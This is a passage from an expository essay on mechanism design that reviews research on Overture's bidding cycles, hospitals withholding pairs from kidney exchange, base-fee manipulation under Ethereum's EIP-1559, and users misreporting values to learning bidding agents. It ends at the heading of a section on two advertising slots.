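1. The first advertiser bids 60 cents, and the second takes the top position by bidding 61.
2. The first advertiser cannot profitably go higher. It will be in second place whatever it bids, so it drops to 5 cents.
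3. The second advertiser now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, so it drops too.
4. The first advertiser bids 7 cents, the second 8, and the two keep outbidding each other by a cent until the price passes 60 cents and collapses again.

At every step, the advertiser who moves responds sensibly to the other's current bid, but there is no pair of bids at which both want to stop.

Overture also offered software that did this automatically. An advertiser entered the most it would pay for a click, and the program raised the bid one cent at a time to reach the best position available within that limit. The program lowered the bid whenever it could do so without losing the position. When two advertisers on the same search term used such programs, their bids rose gradually and then fell suddenly, in a sawtooth pattern. Edelman and Ostrovsky had data on every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top markets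 from 15 June 2002 to 14 June 2003, and they found this pattern for most search terms and most of the period.

The cycles put the wrong advertiser on top about half the time. They can also cost the seller money. With only one position, the price in the example would average about 33 cents over a cycle, compared with 60 cents in a second-price auction with honest bids.

To estimate the cost in practice, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's revenue with what it would have earned from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism. This extends the second-price auction to several items by charging each winner for the losses they cause the other bidders, and it makes honest bidding a dominant strategy. They took each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value for that week, which can only understate the true value, and assumed that everyone would bid honestly under VCG. Their results give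 VCG revenue as a multiple of actual revenue:

| Search terms | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Popular (at least ten bidders on average) | 1.07 | 1.06 |

VCG would have earned about 7% more on popular terms but about a third less across all terms. The example shows why the number of bidders matters. Edelman and Ostrovsky assumed that an advertisement in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one in first place. If both of the example's advertisers get a position, the winner of the top one takes only 22.3% of the other's potential clicks, each worth 60 cents, so VCG charges the winner 13 cents per click. With many more bidders, each winner pushes more rivals down or off the page and pays more.

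Edelman and Ostrovsky consider the popular terms more relevant, because the number of bidders on valuable terms was growing, and they note that all their ratios are lower bounds. Even so, the figures do not show that bidding cycles reduced Overture's total revenue. The comparison also changes both the payment rule and the bidding behaviour, so it cannot isolate the effect of the cycles.

Strategic bidding probably explains the sawtooth. Advertisers' values change over time, but they are unlikely to rise by a cent at a time for hours and then collapse, again and again. The evidence for later years is weaker. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for almost two weeks in 2005, after both companies had switched to auctions based on the second-price rule. The top advertisement typically kept its place for only 14 minutes. The researchers had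 no data on the bids, so they could not rule out technical causes for the changes.

Bidders at Overture clearly adapted to one another, often within minutes, but there is no sign that the auction was stable at first and failed only after they learned to beat it. Bidding cycles were already widespread when the data begin, and no one had proved the design optimal. Vickrey's equilibrium for the first-price auction assumes that bidders choose once, without seeing the other bids. Overture let bidders see other bids and revise their own, so that assumption never held there.

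### Hospitals in kidney exchange

Many patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose blood or tissue type is incompatible with theirs. In a kidney exchange, two or more of these patient–donor pairs swap donors. US law forbids paying for organs, so the mechanism is a computer program that receives a list of pairs and selects swaps, usually to produce as many transplants as possible, with extra weight for some patients.

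When the economist Alvin Roth and his colleagues proposed the first large-scale kidney exchange designs in 2004 and 2005, they paid close attention to whether patients and their surgeons would have reason to report honestly. That problem shrank as blood testing became more standardised. Meanwhile, exchange spread from single hospitals and small networks to platforms that served many hospitals. *Free riding and participation in large scale, multi-hospital kidney exchange* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2014) describes how this made hospitals strategic participants too. A hospital could arrange the easy swaps among its own patients and send the platform only the patient-donor pairs that were hard to match. The platform would still find the best set of swaps for the pairs it received, but not for all the pairs that existed.

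The easy pairs matter because of blood types. Patients with type O blood can receive a kidney only from a type O donor, while type O donors can give to patients of any type. This makes a pair with a type A patient and a type O donor especially valuable to a platform. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2018) considers a hospital with two such pairs. The hospital can perform two transplants by swapping their donors. If it submits the pairs to a platform, each has about an 80% chance of a match, so the hospital expects only 1.6 transplants. A hospital that wants the best for its own patients therefore keeps both pairs, even though they would add about three transplants to the platform's total because their O donors could help patients elsewhere.

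A platform could promise every hospital at least as many transplants as it could perform alone. Ashlagi and Roth report a proof that no mechanism can always keep this promise, include every patient it could add without dropping another, and make submitting all pairs a dominant strategy. The conflict is much milder on average than in the worst case, however. They simulated 16 hospitals with an average of ten pairs each:

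| Hospitals' behaviour and platform's rule | Transplants |
|---|---|
| Submit all pairs; platform maximises the total | 88.81 |
| Submit all pairs; platform keeps the promise to each hospital | 88.08 |
| Keep pairs they can match internally; platform maximises the total | 76.89 |

The last figure includes the hospitals' internal transplants. The promise reduces the total by less than one transplant, whereas withholding reduces it by about twelve, or 13%. The promise does not remove every reason to withhold, so Ashlagi and Roth also designed a "bonus mechanism", which gives a hospital's hard-to-match patients a better chance of a match if the hospital also submits its easy-to-match pairs. With enough hospitals, submitting all pairs is then close to an equilibrium. *Designing a kidney exchange program in Germany* reports a similar conflict in simulations. Staying out of a national programme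 could benefit some hospitals, but fragmentation reduced the total number of transplants in every scenario.

Agarwal and colleagues combined national transplant records with data from the three largest US platforms. They found that 62% of the 4,376 exchange transplants between January 2008 and early December 2014 took place within a single hospital and outside those platforms. This figure alone does not show that hospitals had adapted, because exchange began within single hospitals and some may have carried on as before.

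The use of type O donors is stronger evidence. In swaps that hospitals arranged internally, 22.8% of O donors gave to patients with other blood types. At the National Kidney Registry, the largest platform, the figure was 6.5%, and about half of those transplants went to patients whose antibodies made them very hard to match. So hospitals were using scarce donors for patients who had other options. *Building Kidney Exchange Programmes in Europe* also reports that some large American hospitals do most of their exchanges internally and submit only their hard-to-match pairs to national programmes.

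But hospitals had other reasons to stay away. About 35% of hospitals performing 50 kidney transplants a year took part in the National Kidney Registry, compared with about 80% of those performing 250. If hospitals cared only about getting their own patients transplanted, the small ones would have had the most reason to join, since they find few matches internally. Agarwal and colleagues attribute their low participation partly to cost. The registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for extra tests and administration. A transplant's estimated benefit is far larger, at $1.1 million, but most of it goes to patients and insurers.

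Agarwal and colleagues estimated that full coordination would add 200 to 440 transplants a year to a total of about 800, an increase of 25% to 55%. This estimate covers every cause of fragmentation, including fees and paperwork, so it overstates the loss from hospitals' response to the matching rule. Under most of their assumptions, the loss due to the rule alone was smaller, though still significant. The most direct evidence of waste, the misuse of O donors, accounts for only about 250 lost transplants over the seven years. In a later version of the paper, Agarwal, Ashlagi and Azevedo conclude that fixing the problem would take either a mandate or both new matching rules and changes to how hospitals are reimbursed.

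Kidney exchange is the clearest of the three cases in which the model behind a sound design left out some participants. Patients and surgeons still had reasons to be honest, but the assumption that the model included every participant failed because hospitals decided which patients to enter in the program.

Platforms have since tried to attract pairs that are easier to match. The national pilot programme considered giving more priority to swaps within the same hospital, so that hospitals would risk less by submitting pairs they could match themselves (Sandholm, Gentry and colleagues, 2013). The National Kidney Registry (2024) reports that more compatible pairs, who could go ahead with a transplant without a swap, now take part. It says they brought in O donors and helped cut the median wait for type O from 3.4 to 2.5 months. The registry also lets people donate immediately in return for a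 voucher that a relative can redeem for a kidney later. The New York Times, quoted in Roth's blog post *NKR in the NYT* (2025), reported that the vouchers helped expand the pool, but that some patients died or became too sick before they could use them.

Transplants through kidney exchange in the US nearly doubled between 2014 and 2024, when they made up about 1,500, or 23.4%, of the 6,419 kidney transplants from living donors (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*). That total does not show how many swaps stayed within one hospital, and neither does the registry's own count of 1,743 transplants for 2024, because it includes direct donations as well as swaps (Shannon, 2025, *Estimating Potential U.S. Government Cost Savings*). The market remains divided among several platforms. The national programme began matching in 2010 but was still officially a pilot in July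 2025, as the title of HRSA's *Transplant Centers Participating in the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program* (2025) indicates.

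## Can participants profit from actions the proof left out?

The kidney exchange model left out some participants. A model can also include all the right participants but leave out an action they can take, or a reason they might have for taking it. EIP-1559, the rule that sets transaction fees on the Ethereum blockchain, is a well-studied example. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain*, Roughgarden (2020) proved the rule's main properties eight months before it took effect in August 2021. Other researchers have since found profitable actions that the proof did not cover.

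### Blocks, base fees and tips

Ethereum is a public record of transactions that many computers share. Its users send one another a currency, ether, and run programs that trade or lend it. New transactions enter the record in batches, called blocks, about every 12 seconds. For each block, the protocol (the rules built into the software) picks one block producer at random, with better odds for those who have put up more ether as a stake. That producer alone decides which waiting transactions go into the block and in what order.

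Ethereum blocks have limited room. Before EIP-1559, users bid for that room in a first-price auction, so the right bid depended on guesses about everyone else's. A second-price auction would not have solved the problem, because Vickrey's proof assumes an honest auctioneer, and the block producer running the auction could add fake bids. If there is room for one transaction and users bid 10 and 7, the producer can insert a fake bid of 9.99 and collect 9.99 instead of 7.

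EIP-1559 sets a price that the current producer cannot influence. For every transaction, users must pay a base fee per unit of gas, which the protocol burns, or destroys. They can add a tip, which goes to the producer, and they set a cap on the total price per unit. Suppose the base fee is 100 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). A user who offers a tip of 4 with a cap of 200 pays 104 per unit of gas. A user who offers a tip of 10 with a cap of 105 pays 105, so the producer receives only 5.

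After each block, the protocol adjusts the base fee $b$:

$$b_{\text{next}} = b\left(1 + \frac{1}{8}\cdot\frac{s - s^*}{s^*}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the amount of gas in the block just published and $s^*$ is the target, which is half the maximum block size. A full block raises the base fee by 12.5%, an empty block lowers it by 12.5%, and a block of the target size leaves it unchanged. A full block followed by an empty one leaves the fee at 63/64 of its original level. These adjustments are meant to find the price at which demand matches the target.

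Burning the base fee prevents private refunds. If the producer kept the fee, a user who valued a transaction at only 60 could pay the required 100 and get 40 back privately. Roughgarden showed that such deals would turn the rule back into a first-price auction.

### What Roughgarden proved

Roughgarden's proof gives three guarantees, each for a single block:

- A myopic producer, who cares only about revenue from the current block, does best by including every transaction that covers the base fee, and gains nothing by adding fake ones.
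- Users have an obvious best bid, which is the base fee plus a small tip if the transaction is worth that much to them. This holds unless demand has suddenly outgrown the available room.
- No private deal between the producer and users can increase their combined gain.

All three hold because the base fee depends only on earlier blocks. Suppose it is 100, and three users value their transactions at 130, 110 and 90 per unit of gas. If the block has room for all three, each user faces a fixed price, which is worth paying for the first two users but not the third. The producer earns a tip on every transaction it includes, while a fake transaction would cost it 100 per unit in burned fees. Tips only move money between the users and the producer, so their combined gain is 30 + 10 = 40. Including the third transaction would burn 100 for a transaction worth 90, reducing the combined gain to 30.

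When demand jumps, a block may not have room for every transaction that can pay the base fee. Tips then decide who gets in, and users are back in a first-price auction until the base fee catches up. Chung and Shi (2021) proved in *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* that if blocks have a maximum size, no mechanism that ever confirms a transaction can both make honesty a dominant strategy for users and rule out profitable deals between the producer and a single user. In light of results like this, Roughgarden has called EIP-1559 "optimally incentive-compatible".

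### A producer who looks ahead

The size of each block affects the next block's base fee. This doesn't matter to a myopic producer, but it does to one who expects to produce another block soon. Roughgarden considered the extreme case of a producer who controls every block. This producer could publish empty blocks until the base fee was close to zero. By the formula above, 35 empty blocks would cut it by 99%. The producer could then keep blocks at or below the target size and collect in tips what users had been paying in base fees.

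He thought that a cartel of producers would struggle to do the same, because each member would earn more by filling its own block while the others gave up revenue. He also argued that if production is spread over many independent producers, each produces a block so rarely that giving up revenue now would only help others.

Azouvi, Goren and colleagues (2023), in *Base Fee Manipulation In Ethereum's EIP-1559 Transaction Fee Mechanism*, kept most of Roughgarden's model but dropped the assumption of myopia. They found that a single producer with much less than half of all blocks could profit from the following strategy:

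1. The producer publishes an empty block and gives up the tips it would have earned.
2. The base fee falls by an eighth.
3. If the producer also gets the next block, it fills that block only to the target size, which keeps the base fee low. Users offer larger tips, because their total cost is still slightly lower than before.
4. The producer continues in this way until someone else gets a turn.

Suppose the base fee $b$ is 100 and the usual tip $e$ is 4, so users normally pay 104. An empty block lowers the base fee to 87.5. Let $a$ be the share of the usual tip that users save under the manipulation. With $a = 0.5$, they pay 102, of which the protocol burns 87.5 and the producer gets 14.5. In general, the producer gets $fb + (1-a)e$ per unit of gas, where $f = 1/8$ is the adjustment rate in the fee formula.

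Now let $p$ be the producer's share of all blocks, which is also its chance of producing the next one. Once it has a turn, it can expect to produce $1/(1-p)$ blocks in a row, including the current one. An honest producer earns $e$ on each of them, for a total of $e/(1-p)$. A manipulating producer earns nothing on the first block and $fb + (1-a)e$ on each of the others, of which it can expect $p/(1-p)$. Manipulation therefore pays if

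$$p > \frac{e}{fb + (1-a)e}$$

In the example, the threshold is 4/14.5, or about 28%. A producer with 30% of blocks would earn about 9% more in tips than an honest one, while a producer with 20% would earn 27.5% less. The threshold depends heavily on how large tips are compared with the base fee. With $a = 0.5$, the formula gives:

| Tip as a share of the base fee | Share of blocks needed |
|---|---|
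| 1% | 8% |
| 4% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 25% | 100% |

The profit also depends on how users respond. If they kept offering a tip of 4 after the base fee fell, the producer would earn no more than usual on the later blocks and would never recover what it gave up on the empty one. Users have some reason to offer more, because the lower fee attracts extra demand while the producer still fills blocks only to the target, so they have to outbid one another. But they would have to notice the change within seconds, and Azouvi and colleagues point out that this brings back the complicated bidding that EIP-1559 was meant to remove. Burning fees makes the remaining ether more valuable, and the manipulation reduces the amount burned, so everyone who holds ether bears the cost.

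### Is myopia a reasonable assumption?

Myopia is a good approximation for a producer with only a 1% chance of producing the next block. But block production is concentrated. Roughgarden noted in 2020 that the two largest groups of producers each had over 20% of Ethereum's computing power, which then determined the odds of producing a block. In 2023, Azouvi and colleagues cited a single entity with more than 30% of the stake. They also argued that people who lock up at least 32 ether, then worth over $50,000, are unlikely to ignore the future.

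Small producers may have reason to look ahead too. Since Ethereum began choosing producers by stake, producers have known their turns 32 to 62 blocks in advance, according to Azouvi and colleagues. In the example, a producer who knows that it has two turns in a row gives up 4 on the first block and is sure to get 14.5 on the second, whatever its overall share. At 12 seconds per block, Ethereum produces 7,200 blocks a day, so a producer with 5% of them would get two consecutive turns about 18 times a day.

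Roughgarden's argument that other producers would spoil the scheme holds only under some conditions. If a producer with 30% of blocks is manipulating the base fee, another with slightly more than 20% may do better by helping to keep it low. It does if a full block would earn it only a fifth more than a target-size one. If the extra room is worth much more than that, the second producer fills its block and the base fee recovers.

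A user can also start the manipulation by paying a producer of any size to leave a block empty. The payment must exceed the tips the producer gives up, $s^*e$. If the user's transactions need $g$ gas, the lower base fee saves the user $gfb$. In the example, the bribe is worthwhile once those transactions would fill about a third of a target-size block, provided other users are slow to raise their tips.

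Halving the adjustment rate $f$ would roughly double the share of blocks a manipulator needs, but the base fee would then respond more slowly to real changes in demand. Averaging the sizes of the last two blocks would make the problem worse. An empty block would lower the fee by only a sixteenth, but the fee would stay there for a second block even if the next block were full. Azouvi and colleagues proposed averaging all past blocks, with older blocks counting for less. If the weight halves with every block, an empty block still lowers the fee by a sixteenth, but a full one then brings it back to about 97% of its original level. In their simulations, this made manipulation much harder to profit from. It slows the fee's response only slightly, since by their formula doubling the base fee takes seven full blocks instead of six.

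Ethereum had not made this change by October 2026. The base fee still depended only on the previous block (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, 2026, *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559*).

Azouvi and colleagues studied the strategy through theory and simulations, and they report no case of its use on Ethereum. It would be visible in the record as an empty block followed by target-size blocks from the same producer with unusually large tips. Producers may hold back because they own ether and do not want to damage confidence in it. Roughgarden gives this as one reason other visible attacks are rare. An empty block may also cost the producer more than the lost tips, because a block's contents can be valuable in themselves.

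### Producers who profit from a block's contents

Roughgarden's proof assumes that producers earn money only from fees. But many Ethereum transactions are trades on automated exchanges, where every trade moves the price. If a large purchase pushes the price of a currency above its level elsewhere, the producer can add its own sale immediately afterwards and keep the difference. Such profits are called maximal extractable value, or MEV. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design with Active Block Producers* (Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden, 2023) adds them to the model. An active producer in this model chooses the block that maximises its private value for the contents plus its net income from fees.

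This undermines the guarantee for users, because a user's best bid now depends on how much the producer can earn from including the transaction, which the user cannot see. Suppose the base fee is 100 and a user values a transaction at 120. If the producer can earn 50 from a trade by including it, the producer will accept a bid of only 60, because 60 + 50 covers the 100 it has to burn. The user saves 40 by underbidding. But if the producer can earn only 20, a bid of 60 fails, and the user loses the gain of 20 that paying 100 would have brought.

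Bahrani and colleagues proved that no change to the fee formula can solve this. With active producers, any mechanism that ever charges users a fee either leaves users without a dominant strategy or lets producers gain by publishing a different block from the one it recommends.

The proof relies on the fee depending only on the block and the bids, since the protocol cannot observe a producer's private value. Suppose the mechanism charges a user a positive fee for some block. Now keep all the bids the same, but suppose the producer values that block so highly that it would include the user's transaction even if the user bid zero. The fee is the same, because the block and the bids are the same. The user would then do better to bid zero, so an honest bid cannot always be best.

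A mechanism with no fees avoids the problem, but it gives producers no reason to prefer the transactions that users value most. A producer might choose a block worth a little to itself over one worth a great deal to everyone else. Bahrani and colleagues suggest three alternatives. Designers can accept that bidding is complicated, which they say is arguably the current situation. They can restrict what producers can do, using cryptography or trusted hardware. Or they can add further mechanisms, such as competition between producers, that reveal how much producers value a block.

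The damage to EIP-1559 is limited when the producer can extract little from users' transactions. Bahrani and colleagues show that the most a user can gain by underbidding grows with the amount the producer can extract. A user making a simple payment, which offers a producer little to exploit, still has good reason to bid as Roughgarden's proof recommends.

### Entry fees outside the protocol

Roughgarden's third guarantee, about private deals, also covers less than it may seem to. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2025) describes a producer who threatens to exclude every user who does not pay a private entry fee of $5. The producer profits if even one user pays.

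This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the combined gain of the producer and users. The two users from earlier value their transactions at 130 and 110 when the base fee is 100. If the producer demands an entry fee of 20, the first user pays it and the second leaves. The combined gain drops from 40 to 30, but the producer now gets 20 instead of almost nothing.

The threat is less serious for users who can wait. A producer with a small share of blocks can usually delay a transaction by only 12 seconds, so the users most likely to pay are those in a hurry, such as traders. Ganesh and colleagues' model covers one block at a time and does not include waiting.

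One way to remove the incentive for a private fee is to give the producer as much as it could extract by charging one. If a block had unlimited room, the protocol could charge the revenue-maximising price given by Myerson's formula and pass all the revenue to the producer. But calculating that price requires the distribution of users' values. Ganesh and colleagues prove that every mechanism of this kind with unencrypted bids has to rely on such a prior. This brings back the problem of an outdated reserve price. If the best price rose and the protocol's price stayed the same, the producer could profit by privately charging the difference.

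### Heavy use and linked blockchains

Many other blockchains have adopted versions of EIP-1559. Berger and colleagues study a version in which the fee responds exponentially to block size, so that the effects of a full block and an empty one on the fee cancel out exactly. Ethereum's formula approximates this. They ask whether the fee can prevent excessive use over a long period, such as a month, in which the record might grow too large for ordinary computers to store.

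One analysis calculates the cheapest way to use a given amount of gas within a fixed period, without modelling what users want. Apart from extreme cases, this pattern starts with empty blocks until the fee falls to its minimum. Blocks then stay at the target size, which keeps the fee at the minimum for as long as possible, and the remaining use goes into full blocks at the end. The cost of this pattern is a lower limit on what any heavy user or group of users must pay, whatever their motives. A designer can choose the target and adjustment rate so that the limit exceeds what anyone could plausibly spend. The guarantee covers only total use and does not ensure that bids are honest or that the most valuable transactions are included.

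The fee formula can also malfunction without manipulation. *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when several blockchains each run their own version of the formula and pass transactions to one another.

On a single blockchain, let $\lambda$ be the percentage by which demand falls when the fee rises by 1%. If the fee is slightly too high or too low, each new block multiplies the error by about $1 - \lambda/8$. Zhou and colleagues cite a preferred estimate of $\lambda = 12.45$ for Ethereum, which makes this multiplier about −0.56. A fee that is 1% too high is then 0.56% too low after the next block and 0.31% too high after the one after that, and the error keeps shrinking. If $\lambda$ were above 16, the errors would grow. Estimates range from 9.09 to 16.29, so Ethereum is probably stable, but the margin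 may be small.

Links between blockchains add a delay. Some transactions that arrive on one began on another several blocks earlier, in response to fees that have since changed, so the formula keeps correcting for old errors and overshoots. In the simulations by Zhou and colleagues, the delay reduced the range of safe adjustment rates by up to 84.8%. At Ethereum's rate of 1/8, blocks swung between full and nearly empty, and over half were full. The swings also spread to blockchains with more cautious settings.

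Cosmos, a network of linked blockchains, has not yet shown this instability, even though some of its members use rates that Zhou and colleagues consider unsafe. They attribute its absence to weak demand, so the prediction has not yet been properly tested. Polkadot, another such network, uses much lower rates, which keep the base fee steady but leave users competing through tips when blocks fill up, much as they did before EIP-1559.

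### Why a proof cannot list every action

Within a single block, Roguhgarden's proof covers every combination of transactions, including fake ones, that a producer could choose and every bid that a user could make. That would be enough if nothing outside the game affected anyone's payoff. But on Ethereum, anyone can publish a program that pays out under conditions they choose. Chung and Shi note that such programs make it easy for producers and users to make binding side deals.

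In the proof, a myopic producer who leaves a block empty loses only the tips from that block. If anyone offers more than that for an empty block, leaving it empty becomes more profitable than honesty. They might want lower fees, hope to delay a rival's trade or have bet on the base fee. To rule this out, a proof would need an upper limit on every payment an outsider might offer, including payments connected with products that do not exist yet. Auctions have the same weakness if bidders can pay one another.

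Later proofs can have the same gap. *On the Welfare of EIP-1559 with Patient Bidders* (Babaioff and Nisan, 2026) studies the fee formula when users are willing to wait. It shows that, under mild conditions and given some extra blocks, an exponential version with Ethereum's adjustment rate achieves at least seven eighths of the best possible total value. The result holds for any pattern of demand, but it assumes that producers never leave out a transaction that would fit. Babaioff and Nisan justify this assumption by noting that a myopic producer gains nothing by leaving one out. A producer who publishes empty blocks to lower the fee violates the assumption.

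When a theorem's assumptions are stated carefully, people can see where it might fail. Roughgarden said that his guarantees assumed myopic producers, and he discussed what might happen if they were not. Azouvi and colleagues found their counterexample by changing that assumption and keeping most of the others. Bahrani and colleagues did the same with the assumption that producers care only about fees, and they write that impossibility results should "guide rather than discourage" further work.

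An attacker can use this information as easily as a defender. A large producer can use the threshold formula to work out when manipulation would be profitable, but everyone else can use it to see that they should watch the largest producer's share of blocks and the ratio of tips to the base fee. Risks from unstated assumptions are harder to guard against. According to Zhou and colleagues, existing models of the fee formula did not account for traffic between blockchains, so a designer who checked every condition in those models would still have missed the risk. To find such gaps, designers need to search the running system for profitable deviations as well as review the proof.

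## Does honesty stay the best policy when learning programs bid?

A proof can stop applying even when participants do nothing but bid, if they leave the bidding to programs. Online advertisers, for example, typically tell a program what a click is worth to them, and the program then bids for them in a long series of auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan showed that telling the program the truth is often not the best policy in second-price auctions, even though honest bidding is a dominant strategy in each one. First-price auctions can give advertisers more reason to be honest with their programs, although nobody should bid their true value in them.

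In the model, two users want an item that a seller auctions repeatedly, and each user's value for it never changes. Before the first auction, each user reports a value, true or false, to their own learning agent. The agents then bid against each other, each trying to maximise its user's gain as if the reported value were true. They choose from a grid of allowed bids, such as whole cents, and never bid above the reported value. The users care about their average gain across all the auctions, measured by their true values.

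### How the agents learn

The main result concerns agents that use multiplicative weights, also called the exponential-weights rule. *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which every allowed bid starts with a weight of 1 and the agent picks each bid with a probability proportional to its weight. After each auction, the agent calculates the payoff $u$ that each bid would have earned against the rival's actual bid, then multiplies that bid's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

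Suppose the reported values are 1 and 0.5, and bids must be multiples of 0.25. A learning rate of 1 is unrealistically fast but makes the changes easy to see. In the first auction, the high-value agent happens to bid 0.25. In the second, it bids 0.75. The low-value agent learns the following:

| Low-value agent's bid | Would have earned in auction 1 | Probability in auction 2 | Would have earned in auction 2 | Probability in auction 3 |
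|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 29% | 0 | 29% |
| 0.25 | 0.125 (tie) | 33% | 0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 38% | 0 | 38% |

The first auction moves the agent towards bidding its true value of 0.5. The agent learns nothing from the second, because none of its possible bids would have won.

### Why the loser stops learning

Kolumbus and Nisan proved that in a second-price auction this lack of feedback becomes permanent. The low-value agent never becomes less likely to bid 0.5, since that bid always does at least as well as any lower one. Each time it bids 0.5, the high-value agent learns that any bid above 0.5 would have won and any bid below 0.5 would have earned nothing. As a result, the probability that the high-value agent bids 0.5 or less shrinks geometrically, so that agent makes only a limited number of such bids, however long the series lasts. The low-value agent learns only from those few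 auctions. After that, all its bids earn zero, so its weights stop changing.

In the long run, the high-value agent spreads its bids evenly between 0.5 and 1, because all bids in that range earn the same. The low-value agent goes on bidding anywhere from 0 to 0.5, with higher bids somewhat more likely because they won a few auctions at the start. If its bids were spread evenly, the winner would pay 0.25 on average. In a simulation of five million auctions, the winner paid about 0.27, whereas honest bidding would have produced a price of 0.5.

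The item goes to the right user, but the seller loses almost half the revenue. Neither agent has failed at its task. The low-value agent could not have earned anything with a different fixed bid, so it has no regret. The second-price auction has many equilibria besides the honest one, and the agents have settled into one of them. Nothing in the learning rule steers them towards honest bidding. Kolumbus and Nisan saw similar behaviour with another standard no-regret algorithm and in the multi-slot version of the second-price auction that search engines use.

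### Lying to one's own agent

Suppose a user with a value of 0.4 faces a rival whose reported value is 0.5. If the user is honest, their agent soon loses every auction and they gain nothing. If the user instead reports a value of 1, the agents behave exactly as in the simulation above. The user's agent wins nearly every auction at an average price of 0.27, so the user gains about 0.13 per win.

Vickrey's proof treats the top rival bid as given, but over a long series of auctions, overstating a bidder's value changes what the rival's agent learns to bid. Larger overstatements work better because an agent with a very high reported value has few bids below 0.5 to try, so the rival's agent gets even less of the feedback that would have pushed its bids up.

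Exaggerating is risky, though. When one report is very high, the winner pays about half of the lower report. If the rival had reported 0.9 instead of 0.5, the user would win at an average price of at least 0.45 and lose money. Kolumbus and Nisan found that the highest possible report is the best reply only if the rival's report is below a limit slightly less than twice the user's true value, or a little under 0.8 here. Many pairs of reports are therefore equilibria. The losing user has no particular reason to choose one report over another, so even the seller's revenue is hard to predict.

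The same incentive exists outside auctions. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, study it in general, as a "meta-game" in which users choose what to tell their agents. They call the meta-game manipulation-free if honesty by all users is an equilibrium. One of their examples has two firms that each choose how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus the total quantity, and each unit costs either firm 1/2 to make. Each firm tells its agent a production cost, and the agents learn how much to produce:

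| Costs reported by firms A and B | Quantities | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 (honest) | 1/6 and 1/6 | 0.667 | 1/36 | 1/36 |
| 3/8 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/8 | 0.625 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| 2/5 and 2/5 (equilibrium) | 1/5 and 1/5 | 0.6 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

Firm A gains by understating its cost because its agent then produces more and B's agent responds by producing less. When both firms do this, they earn less than if both had been honest, and their customers pay a lower price. In the second-price auction, by contrast, the seller loses money from the lie.

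An agent adjusts to what its rivals do but does not consider how its own behaviour affects what they learn. A user can exploit this by giving the agent false instructions. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that even a participant with a dominant strategy can gain this way. This happens whenever the participant would do better by publicly committing to another action and letting the rival respond, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports.

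### First-price auctions

In a first-price auction, an agent that bids more than it needs to wastes money and learns to bid less. If its bid falls below the rival's value, the rival's agent can profit by outbidding it and learns to bid more. These pressures push the price towards the rival's value. In simulations with values of 1 and 0.5, the high-value agent learned to win at a price of about 0.5.

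The users therefore face nearly the same situation as in a second-price auction with honest bids. A user with a value of 0.4 who reports 1 would win but pay about 0.5, and so lose money. Honesty towards the agent is then the best policy whatever the other user reports, except that lying may bring a gain that vanishes over time.

Kolumbus and Nisan proved this for mean-based agents, provided the long-run distribution of bids converges. They conjectured that multiplicative weights does not need this condition. *Optimal Type-Dependent Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Autobidding Agents with Budgets* (2025) extends the result to auctions with a reserve price. If the bids converge, the winning bid almost always approaches the higher of the reserve and the second-highest value.

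The no-regret property would not be enough on its own. Suppose both users have a value of 1 and their agents always match each other's bids, using 0, 0.46, 0.64 and 0.73 equally often. Each agent wins half the auctions and earns an average of about 0.271 per auction. The best single fixed bid, 0.47, would also win half the time but earn only 0.265, so neither agent has any regret. Yet the seller receives an average of 0.46 for an item worth 1 to both users.

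Some no-regret algorithms can settle into this pattern, but mean-based ones cannot. Against these four bids, a bid of 0.01 never does worse than a bid of 0 and does better whenever the rival bids 0. Its total past payoff becomes larger, so a mean-based agent stops bidding 0. The same reasoning then applies to the lowest remaining bid, until only bids close to 1 are left.

Two papers from June 2026 replace the condition that bids settle with different assumptions about how the agents learn. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) studies online gradient ascent, in which an agent keeps a probability for each bid and, after every auction, shifts the probabilities a little in the direction that would have earned it more. If the two bidders with the highest values use this method, the seller's average revenue ends up no more than two bid steps below the second-highest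 value. The other bidders can do anything except bid above their values. Earlier proofs that covered gradient ascent required at least three bidders to share the highest value.

This gives the first-price result considerably more support, but it doesn't settle the conjecture about multiplicative weights, because gradient ascent is not mean-based. It also concerns only averages over time, so the bids themselves may keep changing.

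*Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) examines how long a seller has to wait for average revenue to approach the second-highest value. Its agents meet a stricter standard than no regret. In hindsight, an agent would have gained almost nothing by following any rule of the form "whenever I bid 0.3, bid 0.4 instead". With $k$ bid steps between 0 and 1, average revenue comes within a few steps of the second-highest value after roughly $k^7$ auctions, ignoring constants. At one auction per millisecond, that would take about three hours with 10 steps but about 25 years with 50.

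The bound is probably far too pessimistic. In simulations with 10 steps and three bidders, revenue came within one step of the second-highest value much sooner than the bound. A finer grid eventually brought in more revenue but took longer. The waiting time matters in practice because large sellers have adopted first-price auctions. Ipsen and Skoulakis note that Google Ad Manager, which sells advertising space on websites, switched to them in March 2019.

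### Two advertising slots

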